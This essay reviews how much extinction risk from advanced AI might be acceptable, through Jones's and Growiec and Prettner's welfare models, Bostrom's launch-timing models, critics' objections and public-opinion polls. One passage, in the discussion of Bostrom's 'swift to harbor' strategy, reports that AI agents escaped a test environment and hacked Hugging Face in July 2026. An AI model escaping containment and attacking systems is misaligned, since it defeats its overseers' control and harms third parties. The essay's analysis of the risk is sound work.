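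The yearly risk might also grow with the economy, for example through pollution or new weapons. If it kept rising with consumption, the planner would never go ahead. If it levelled off, the planner would accept at most about 1 in 11,000 a year, which is still almost 9,000 times Russell's looser limit. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would probably avoid transformative AI unless it were almost completely safe.

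### Why the two papers disagree

At a curvature of 2, the break-even risk is 4.9 percent in Jones's paper and 0.0012 percent in Growiec and Prettner's. Different growth assumptions can't explain the gap, since Growiec and Prettner assume much faster AI-driven growth than Jones does, which should make the planner accept more risk.

The main cause of the difference is the value placed on being alive. Jones bases it on evidence of what Americans will pay to avoid danger, which makes a year of life worth 6 years' consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead give life zero utility at the minimum consumption needed to survive, so its value depends on how far above that minimum people already are. Their formula produces the figures in their table only if current consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum. Average consumption of $47,000 a year would be plausible, but the ratio would then hold only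 if a person could survive on $1 a year.

People that far above subsistence are very close to the ceiling on utility, so growth can add almost nothing to their lives. A year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption at a curvature of 1.5, and 47,000 years' at a curvature of 2. If average consumption is $40,000 a year, a year of life is worth about $17 million in the first case and nearly $1.9 billion in the second, compared with $250,000 in Jones's paper.

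The next table keeps Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but replaces their value of life with Jones's.

| Curvature | Break-even risk in Growiec and Prettner's table | Break-even risk if a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.0012% | 8% |

The two papers broadly agree when they use the same value of life. A less drastic change, assuming that people need one-fiftieth of current consumption to survive, also has a large effect. The limit on acceptable extinction risk is then about 9 percent at a curvature of 1.5 and 1 percent at 2.

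Citing 0.28 percent as the limit that ordinary risk aversion implies would therefore be a mistake. There may be good reasons to value humanity's survival far more than the sum of individual lives. Jones acknowledges that his planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and that many people would disagree. But anyone who wants a stricter limit for this reason should add the extra value explicitly and defend it. Growiec and Prettner's very high value of life seems instead to come from a choice of units.

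### How much to spend on lowering the risk

A planner who decides to go ahead should still want to make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI for granted and asks how much that safety is worth. He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent and which Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to avoid by cutting back economic activity. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, this would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year if the money eliminated the risk.

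Jones then builds a more detailed model of a 1 percent risk that arrives after ten years. He assumes that safety spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. In the March 2025 version of the paper, if the planner cares only about people alive today, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the planner also cares about one future generation of the same size, the best level of spending rises to 29.5 percent. Jones repeated the calculation 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was zero in about a third of the runs.

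These results look far too high by Jones's own standard. Ten years at 15.8 percent of GDP would cost about $134,000 per American. At $10 million a life, lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person. The model seems to include the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. With this corrected, his baseline assumptions would justify spending nothing on a 1 percent risk, about 8 percent of GDP on a 5 percent risk (the median estimate in the survey by Grace and colleagues), and 15.8 percent on a 10 percent risk.

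The case for spending much more than the world does now still holds after this correction. The model still works for anyone who puts the risk at 5 percent or more. Even at a 1 percent risk, the result of zero spending depends on the very pessimistic assumption that a whole year's GDP spent on safety research would achieve so little. The first few billion dollars would probably do far more good per dollar than the last few trillion. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020.

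Growiec and Prettner also calculate that a planner with logarithmic utility would give up 87.5 percent of everyone's consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. They assume that the economy is growing by 30 percent a year, so even after this sacrifice, consumption would return to its present level in about seven years and keep rising.

### One planner for eight billion people

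Both economic models have one planner who adds up everybody's welfare and makes a decision that exposes everyone to the same risk, but Jones points out that people with different incomes should want to accept different levels of risk. With a curvature of 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 2 percent, someone with average American consumption should refuse to run the AI at all. Someone with half that consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times their yearly consumption, and should want to run it for more than five years, at a total risk of about 10 percent.

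The models also assume that everyone's consumption grows. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) instead separates ordinary households from the owners of AI, who may capture most of the gains. The owners could afford to compensate the households but don't have to, and the households can't fully insure themselves against losing out. In this model, households that are risk-averse enough will pay to block AI even though its total benefits exceed its total costs. They do so mainly because AI might succeed and leave them poorer, not because it might cause extinction. A break-even risk based on average consumption may therefore be well above what most people would accept.

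A planner also has no rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a planner with two competing developers. The planner counts the loss that a catastrophe would cause both developers, and so requires a larger reward than they do before deploying AGI. The developers race instead, and those who most fear a catastrophe and most distrust their rival's safety measures have the strongest incentive to hurry.

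### How much the future counts

Jones's planner gives future people a little weight. At a discount rate of 2 percent, a year of human life a century from now counts for about 14 percent as much as one today. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), which covers both extinction and individual death, notes that mortality alone can lead people to discount the future this way. A person has reason to care less about a year they may not live to see, but other people will be alive then unless humanity goes extinct.

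As one would expect on the impersonal view, faster growth justifies less extinction risk when the planner discounts the future less. With infinite consumption and a curvature of 2, lowering the discount rate from 2 percent to 0.55 percent cuts the break-even risk from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent. The break-even risk approaches zero as the discount rate approaches zero, because the planner would be risking an endless future for a limited gain.

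The result reverses if AI also halves mortality. At the lower discount rate, the break-even risk rises from 30 percent to 91 percent because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed. When fewer people die, the population grows faster for ever, and a patient planner counts all the additional people. Jones also tries a version in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans then justifies a risk of at most 50 percent, which is still very high but well below 91 percent because the population no longer grows for ever.

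### When nobody knows the risk

A planner who had to launch now or never could compare the break-even risk with their best estimate of the actual risk. If the planner can wait, waiting may be better, as it may be for the surgical patient. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay until nobody can reduce the risk any further, but his model doesn't include the option to delay.

His figures can show what a delay might be worth. Suppose that AI brings only faster growth, that γ is 2 and that launching today carries a 4 percent risk. This is below the break-even risk of 4.9 percent, so launching is better than never launching. But waiting a year would be better still if it cut the risk to just under 3.9 percent.

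Waiting for information can be worth even more. Suppose the planner's 4 percent is an average, because the AI is equally likely to be completely safe or to carry an 8 percent risk. If research could show which, the planner could launch the safe AI and reject the dangerous one. On Jones's figures, this would be better than launching immediately even if the research took 25 years. The planner can wait that long because extra growth adds little when utility has a ceiling. If AI could also halve mortality, the planner would lose much more with each year of delay.

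People may discover some dangers of a technology only by using it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a company that learns both by waiting and by expanding its technology. Expansion is risky because the company can't reverse it. The company may expand too fast, either because it would bear only part of the harm or because it would get more than its share of the gains.

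Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how much the technology can expand in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in. The guarantee holds whatever the company has privately learned and however far its interests differ from society's. This is the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. But to set the first cap, the regulator needs an initial estimate of how likely the technology is to be dangerous.

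## How much risk is a much longer life worth?

Jones found that an AI that halved death rates could justify an extinction risk of more than 25 percent. Bostrom treats longer life as the main reward. In the simplest model in his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, launching superintelligence today would raise the average person's life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. That model counts only people alive now and compares launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom's later models include the option of waiting, and the best choice in them is often to wait months or years.

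### The 97 percent result

Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). He considers this estimate conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people.

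If *P* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the average person (1 − *P*) × 1,400 expected years and never launching gives 40. Launching gives more if

*P* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life in each case. At a constant death rate of *m*, people live for another 1/*m* years on average, so launching is better than never launching if

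*P* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Doubling the quality of life raises the 97 percent cut-off only to 98.6 percent. It matters much more when the gain in years is small. If people gained only 20 years, doubling the quality of life would raise the cut-off from 33 to 67 percent.

The 97 percent figure also depends on people caring as much about a year of life a thousand years from now as about next year. Many of Bostrom's later models discount the future by 3 percent a year, in addition to the chance of dying. The remaining life of someone with a death rate of *m* is then worth 1/(*m* + 0.03) years, or 18.2 years without superintelligence and 32.6 with it. The cut-off falls to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44 percent. Even if people could live for ever, it would rise only to 45 percent. When a reader objected that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary,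 but said that with discounting even a billion-year lifespan would not always justify an immediate launch.

### How long to wait

A patient can postpone surgery until a safer method is available. In Bostrom's timing models, safety research reduces the risk of AI catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. At 10 percent a year, for example, a 20 percent risk falls to 18 percent after one year and 16.2 percent after two. The models also assume that people die at a constant rate of 2.5 percent a year.

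If only the length of life matters, these assumptions imply that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *s*),

where *s* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. When the risk falls by 10 percent a year, *s* is about 0.105 and the cut-off is 19 percent. Someone facing a 20 percent risk should wait only eight months, and someone facing a 5 percent risk should not wait at all.

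The table gives the best delay in some of the cases Bostrom worked out. Each column of delays adds an assumption to those in the columns to its left. The last column gives the risk remaining at launch under all the assumptions.

| Risk now, and yearly fall | Length of life only | Plus 3% discounting | Plus life twice as good | Plus diminishing value of extra years | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
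| 5%, falling by 10% | None | None | None | None | 5% |
| 20%, falling by 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years | 18% |
| 20%, falling by 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years | 4% |
| 50%, falling by 1% | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years | 48% |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 21% |
| 80%, not falling | None | Never launch | Never launch | Never launch | – |

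Discounting future years lengthens the delay because most of the reward is centuries away, while the danger is immediate. A better life after the launch shortens it. Bostrom also accounts for the diminishing value of extra years, because few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them.

The best delay is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. If the risk starts at 50 percent and only length of life matters, people should launch immediately if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, wait 9.4 years if it falls by 10 percent and wait 3.9 years if it falls by 50 percent. Waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile when research is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast.

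Even with all the adjustments, the risk at launch is usually high. If research halves the risk every year, the planner still launches when the risk is about 4 percent, twice the highest risk Aaronson said he might accept.

The model's constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year overstates how many people would die during a short delay, because most people alive today will die decades from now. At that rate, 200 million of the eight billion people now alive would die in the coming year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent. With a death rate of 0.8 percent, the cut-off for launching falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent, and the best delay for a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year rises from eight months to about 11 years. The correct delay would be somewhat shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as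 they age, but still many times longer than eight months. The 97 percent result is unaffected because it depends only on how many years people have left in total.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The pace of safety research may vary, and Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have a real AGI to study but have not yet deployed it widely. His resulting strategy, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is for developers to move quickly towards AGI and then be prepared to slow down before full deployment.

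In several of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI becomes available, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five more years and 2 percent after that. The risk falls by almost half in the first 16 months, which would take more than 12 years at 5 percent a year. If AGI is ten years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then, the best pause after it arrives is 3.6 months if the risk is now 20 percent, and 16 months if it is now 50 percent or more. Both pauses end just before research starts to reduce the risk more slowly.

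Bostrom also lets the planner decide how quickly to reach AGI. In the scenario above, if the risk is now 50 percent, the best plan is to skip the ten years of earlier research, then pause for 16 months. "Swift to harbor" can therefore mean launching at an extinction risk of about 26 percent, rather than about 16 percent, to get superintelligence ten years sooner.

This advice depends on Bostrom's guess about when safety research is most productive. Amodei's doubts about how much researchers could have learned from the models of 2023 lend that guess some support. But the burst of progress after AGI arrives may depend on methods that researchers developed beforehand. If so, skipping the early years would also make the pause less useful.

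The strategy also assumes that an AGI is fairly safe until its developer launches it. Bostrom considers that the world might become more dangerous once AGI is available, and when he doubles the death rate during the pause, the best pause becomes shorter. But the AI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment, so a developer cannot assume that a catastrophe would happen only after launch.

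Someone also has to be able to pause AI development at the right moment. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors, because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. He acknowledges that such leads last only a few months, so governments would probably have to impose a 16-month pause. He worries that a government moratorium might exempt the military, that countries might cheat on an international one, and that either might become permanent. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during a pause, causing a dangerous leap in AI when the pause ended.

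One reader objected that many of these describe failed pauses, not the downsides of successful ones. A government still has to consider the chance of failure before it tries to pause. But racing to AGI and then pausing could fail too. If competition prevented that pause, the world would have taken the extra risk without getting the safety research that was supposed to justify it.

Testing could help a developer decide when to end a pause. Bostrom models a planner who thinks the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, and who gets a new, imperfect test result each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15 to 17 percent, because the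 planner launches early after good results. The planner benefits from testing in both cases, but only if it is willing to delay after bad results.

### Who benefits from an early launch

Everyone would have to share one launch date for superintelligence, but the best date may differ greatly from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to provide. If only length of life matters, they lose almost nothing by waiting while they are young, so they should want researchers to bring the risk close to zero first. Someone with a 10 percent chance of dying each year should be willing to launch at a risk of nearly 50 percent, if that risk is falling by 10 percent a year.

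Bostrom argues that prioritising the worst-off favours an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor tend to have less to lose, and the old and sick may not live long enough to benefit from a later launch. He also considers the opposite view, that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. That view would justify much longer delays, because the old would gain little from an early launch and the young would have the most to lose.

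He rejects it partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value staying alive, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so. Bostrom accepts that grandparents might want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but he thinks younger people's concern for their parents and grandparents would roughly cancel this out.

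All these calculations assume that everyone gets the longer life. A reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires did. Average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and everyone else would gain nothing in return for even a tiny risk of extinction. Bostrom's argument for putting the poor first therefore works only if the poor receive the treatments.

People might also live longer without superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause for an 80 percent risk is 6.3 years, or 18 years if other medical advances first cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400. Another reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such advances are, though he admits they could change his conclusions considerably. Bostrom says progress in extending life has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counts as a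 further reason to pause late. That possibility also supports Russell's view that specialised AI tools could provide many of the benefits people hope to get from AGI.

### Is a 97 percent risk acceptable?

Bostrom told a critic that his simple model shows only that launching advanced AI raises life expectancy up to a certain level of risk, and that it would be highly misleading to call that risk "acceptable" on that basis. The model ignores who gains and who loses, and it treats the thousandth year of a person's life as worth as much as the coming year. He also says none of his models, by itself, supports any particular policy.

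The critic had noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says *P* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch kills. On that reading, the simple model implies that killing 97 percent of people for certain would be worthwhile if the surviving 3 percent could then live 1,400 years on average. Almost everyone would find this horrifying. The critic argued that Bostrom's original gamble is even worse, because a 97 percent chance of killing everyone would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

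Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected results are the same. He added that some people object to unequal outcomes, and a lottery would leave a few people with enormously long lives and everyone else dead. These are good reasons to distinguish the two cases, but they don't answer the point about survivors. Anyone who cares at all whether humanity continues has a reason to think extinction is worse than the deaths of 97 percent of people.

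The critic's objection also applies to Bostrom's less extreme models. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, someone who cares only about length of life should launch when the risk is still 32 percent. Life expectancy would then be 774 years, but there would be almost a one in three chance that nobody survived.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He objects to the paper's focus on people alive today. At 58, he has more to gain from an early launch than most people, but he worries that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he is 65. His reading fits the "swift to harbor" half of Bostrom's slogan better than the "slow to berth" half, since Bostrom favours pausing before deployment in many cases. But a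 developer who wanted to justify racing could easily quote the first half and ignore the second.

### People who want humanity to continue

An analysis that counts only existing people could still count more than how long and how well they live. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but said the wish for the world to continue belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk. He added that he thinks the person-affecting view is worth studying separately because it may be part of a more plausible position, though he does not endorse it as the whole truth.

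Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was much harsher, comparing the view to that of someone willing to kill others to avoid their own death. He argued that applying it in earlier centuries would have led people to gamble humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. He thought almost any politician would be appalled if everyone became infertile, even if the people already alive went on to live happy lives.

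Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future, and often leave later generations to pay the debts. He is right that governments don't treat all possible future people as equals. But giving future generations less weight doesn't mean giving them none, and Habryka's argument requires only that people care somewhat about whether humanity survives.

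How strongly people care about humanity's survival is disputed. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival and that of our loved ones, but Hiller argues that his reasoning is fallacious. A commenter on Bostrom's paper cited research by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

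Even a weak concern for future generations can greatly change the best launch date. One reader rebuilt Bostrom's model and asked how long people would wait if they would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the purely selfish choice is to wait eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Someone willing to accept 1,008 years could wait 11 years, when the risk would be about 6 percent, compared with 19 percent after eight months. Waiting a few years past the selfish optimum shortens life expectancy only slightly but makes extinction much less likely.

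### When future generations count fully

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered delay from the impersonal view. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, 10^23 people could be alive at once. Every second's delay in settling the supercluster would mean losing more than 10 trillion potential lives.

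Bostrom concluded from this that avoiding extinction matters more than speed, though it looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would waste only a tiny fraction of the time available, while extinction would waste all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

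Bostrom's 2026 paper is consistent with this argument. He noted in 2003 that someone who counts only existing people has to balance the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age before they can benefit from new technology. Such a person should care much more about speed. The 2026 paper models that trade-off in detail.

David Thorstad has challenged the claim that reducing existential risk is worth so much. According to Harris's *Summary*, he thinks that the more danger humanity is in, the less it gains from making one catastrophe less likely. If humanity faces a high risk in every century, surviving one danger only gives it a short time before the next. At a constant risk of 1 percent a year, for example, humanity would last another 100 years on average, not billions. Bostrom's 2003 figure therefore holds only if the risk eventually becomes very low. A successful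 superintelligence might reduce the risk that far by protecting people from other dangers, but this is also a reason not to delay it for too long.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects instead that AI replacing humanity would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive but would not necessarily leave the universe empty, since the AI systems could settle other galaxies themselves. The loss might then be no larger than those eight billion lives, and Bostrom's argument for delay would not apply. But this assumes that a civilisation of AI systems would be worth about as much as a human one. If the systems had no experiences, or wanted nothing we would consider valuable, almost everything Bostrom hoped for in 2003 would still be lost.

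Even someone who counts future generations fully should not wait 10 million years, because something else might destroy humanity first. Binder (2021), whose model Bostrom summarises, recommends waiting as long as the yearly proportional increase in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly chance that humanity dies out from another cause. Suppose another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch from 90 to 91 percent, a proportional increase of 1.1 percent. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of extinction from other causes that year is below 1.1 percent.

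Binder's rule is to launch when the risk from AI falls to *h*/(*h* + *s*), where *h* is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes and *s* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk from AI. This is almost the same as the formula for Bostrom's timing model, but it uses humanity's chance of dying out instead of one person's chance of dying. Suppose again that the risk from AI is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. If other dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, the best choice is to wait 29 years and launch at a risk of 0.9 percent. If they carry a 1 percent risk each year, the best choice is to wait only eight years and launch at a risk of about 9 percent.

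## How much risk does the public say it would accept?

Jones and Bostrom calculated how much risk would be worthwhile for people, without surveying them. Pollsters have often asked the public about AI and human extinction, but none appears to have published a poll asking for the highest chance of catastrophe people would accept. The closest is a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, half of whom said they would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life.

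Most polls ask how likely people think a catastrophe is, or whether they would slow AI down to make it safer. As with the surveys of researchers, neither answer shows how much risk people would accept.

### How likely people think a catastrophe is

In a September 2026 poll, 63 percent of US adults said there was at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The London firm Public First ran the poll online for Politico, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Interviewing began four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation and the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, so AI risk was unusually prominent in the news. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

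Other pollsters have asked about extinction in different ways. Most of the US adults YouGov (2025) interviewed for Yahoo thought AI would one day destroy humanity, according to Android Central. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a poll of registered voters for the magazine The Argument. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a text-message survey. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured how concerned people were, not how likely they thought extinction was.

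| Poll | Date | People asked | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Morgan | 2–4 October 2025 | 3,543 Australian adults | Whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next twenty years | 25 percent said it does |
| YouGov for Yahoo | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity one day | More than half thought it likely |
| Jain for The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27 percent thought it likely |
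| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 17 percent almost certain, 20 percent significant, 26 percent moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38 percent very concerned, 35 percent somewhat |

The polls asked questions that are too different to compare directly. Roy Morgan asked about a twenty-year period, while Public First set no time limit. Quinnipiac's figures are the highest, but they measure concern, and people can be very concerned about something they think is unlikely. Opinion has also been changing. Roy Morgan's figure was 20 percent in 2023, and YouGov found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose after March 2025.

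We can't turn most of these answers into probabilities. "Moderate risk" may mean 30 percent to one respondent and 1 percent to another, who calls it moderate because the outcome would be so terrible. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025 and attached numbers to the words. Two-thirds thought it likely, defined as a chance of at least 61 percent, that advanced AI would cause "significant harm to humanity" without proper safeguards. But "significant harm" could mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction, so we can't tell which outcomes respondents had in mind.

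Respondents who say that AI could destroy humanity may not have an AI takeover in mind. In the Yahoo poll, 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. More than half thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, so at least one respondent in ten must have held both beliefs. Both can be true, because people could use an AI less intelligent than themselves to make a plague or start a war. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 percent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

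Politico's results are weak evidence that some people would accept the risk. Although 63 percent of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, only 48 percent wanted to pause its development, so at least 15 percent saw such a risk and did not back a pause. Some of them may have been willing to take the risk, but the whole 15 percent could have come from the 21 percent of respondents who chose neither a pause nor continued development.

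### Trading speed for safety

Most Americans favour slowing AI down when a question mentions no serious downside. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises the same poll. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent would not.

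Support for slowing AI development drops when it could mean losing ground to another country. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that its respondents were split on whether to slow down if the United States might fall behind as a result. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. But respondents rated each goal separately, so the higher rating for human control doesn't show that they would accept falling behind China to get it.

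Politico found that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep America's lead in AI. They may tolerate more risk than other voters, but they may also think there is less of it. In an Economist poll from 18 to 21 September, described in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. A voter who sees little danger can put the race with China first and still be willing to accept very little risk.

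The options a poll offers also affect how radical the public appears. Politico's respondents chose between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing because advanced AI could bring significant benefits, and they favored a pause by 48 to 31 percent. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published between those two polls, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many people who choose a pause over full speed would presumably prefer a slowdown to either. Politico's wording also leaves no good answer for someone who thinks AI is not yet good enough but is too dangerous to keep developing.

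Unlike these American polls, the Australian survey included a figure for how much safer a slowdown would make AI. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 80 percent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Most would support even a 50-year delay.

Whether the ten-year delay is worthwhile depends on what people expect from AI. This can be illustrated with someone who has 40 years left to live and cares only about the length of their own life, assuming that catastrophe means extinction and that 0.8 percent of people die each year during the delay. If AI would give them the 1,400 years that Bostrom imagines, they would live another 1,330 years on average if it were launched now and about 1,295 if it were delayed, so they should reject the delay. If AI would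 add only 20 years, they would live another 57 years on average with an immediate launch and about 58 with a delay, so they should accept it. The Australians who supported the delay may therefore have expected modest benefits from AI or cared about more than their own lifespans.

The support for a 50-year delay is more striking, because a 40-year-old who backs it would be 90 before advanced AI arrives and could expect to miss most of its benefits. The majority may put little value on those benefits, or may be willing to forgo them for the safety of people who will be alive later. Some may also have agreed without thinking about what the delay would mean, which is easy to do in a survey.

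### The nearest thing to a limit

The Australian survey comes closest to measuring acceptance because respondents had to weigh a specific risk against a specific reward. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the technical report to 26 November 2025, so respondents answered before the Hugging Face attack and the public warnings of 2026.

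If half of people refuse a 1 percent risk, the median limit for that bargain is about 1 percent. That is half the risk Aaronson would accept for answers to deep questions, which most people would probably value less than this bargain's reward. Bostrom's simplest model would allow a risk of up to 33 percent for the 20 extra years alone, without a solution to climate change.

If the median were 1 percent, the half who refused that risk might include both people who would accept 1 in 1,000 and people who would accept no risk. Noetel's article doesn't define the catastrophe, state the period the risk covers or say how many respondents were unsure. If people pictured a disaster that killed millions but not everyone, their limit for extinction would presumably be lower.

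Respondents to the same survey set a much stricter standard when asked how safe AI should be. Ninety-four percent expected it to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which Noetel says kills about 150 people a year. An extinction risk of about 1 in 53 million a year would cause the same number of expected deaths among eight billion people. That is within a factor of two of Russell's looser limit of 1 in 100 million a year.

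But many respondents can't have meant this literally. If 94 percent wanted AI to be as safe as flying and only half refused a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, at least 44 percent must have demanded the aviation standard without ruling out the 1 percent risk. Even spread over a century, a 1 percent risk of extinction is more than 5,000 times what the aviation standard allows. People who are asked only about safety have no reason to accept less than the best standard they know. Respondents may also have been thinking of chatbots and self-driving cars, for which a comparison with aircraft makes more sense.

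Noetel puts the actual danger at at least 4,000 times the aviation level, which would mean about 600,000 expected deaths a year. He compares this to five Dreamliners crashing every day. The comparison makes an unfamiliar risk vivid, but it presents a small chance of one enormous disaster as a steady series of smaller ones. People who would ground the planes after the first day of crashes might react differently to a danger that had not yet killed anyone.

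### Chosen risks and imposed ones

Before researchers asked people what risks they would accept, they tried to infer the answer from behaviour. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that society had found, by trial and error, a roughly acceptable balance between the dangers and benefits of familiar technologies. He estimated the deaths per hour of exposure to activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity, and compared them with the activities' monetary benefits. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times higher when they choose them than when someone else imposes them. He also found that the acceptable risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make about eight times the risk acceptable.

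Starr noticed that the most dangerous activities people chose were about as deadly per hour as disease, which kills roughly 1 person in 100 each year. Dividing that by 1,000 gives a limit of about 1 in 100,000 a year for imposed risks, and an AI catastrophe would be an imposed risk for nearly everyone. But Starr was describing dangers that kill a few people at a time, and a society might well want a stricter limit for one that could kill everyone at once.

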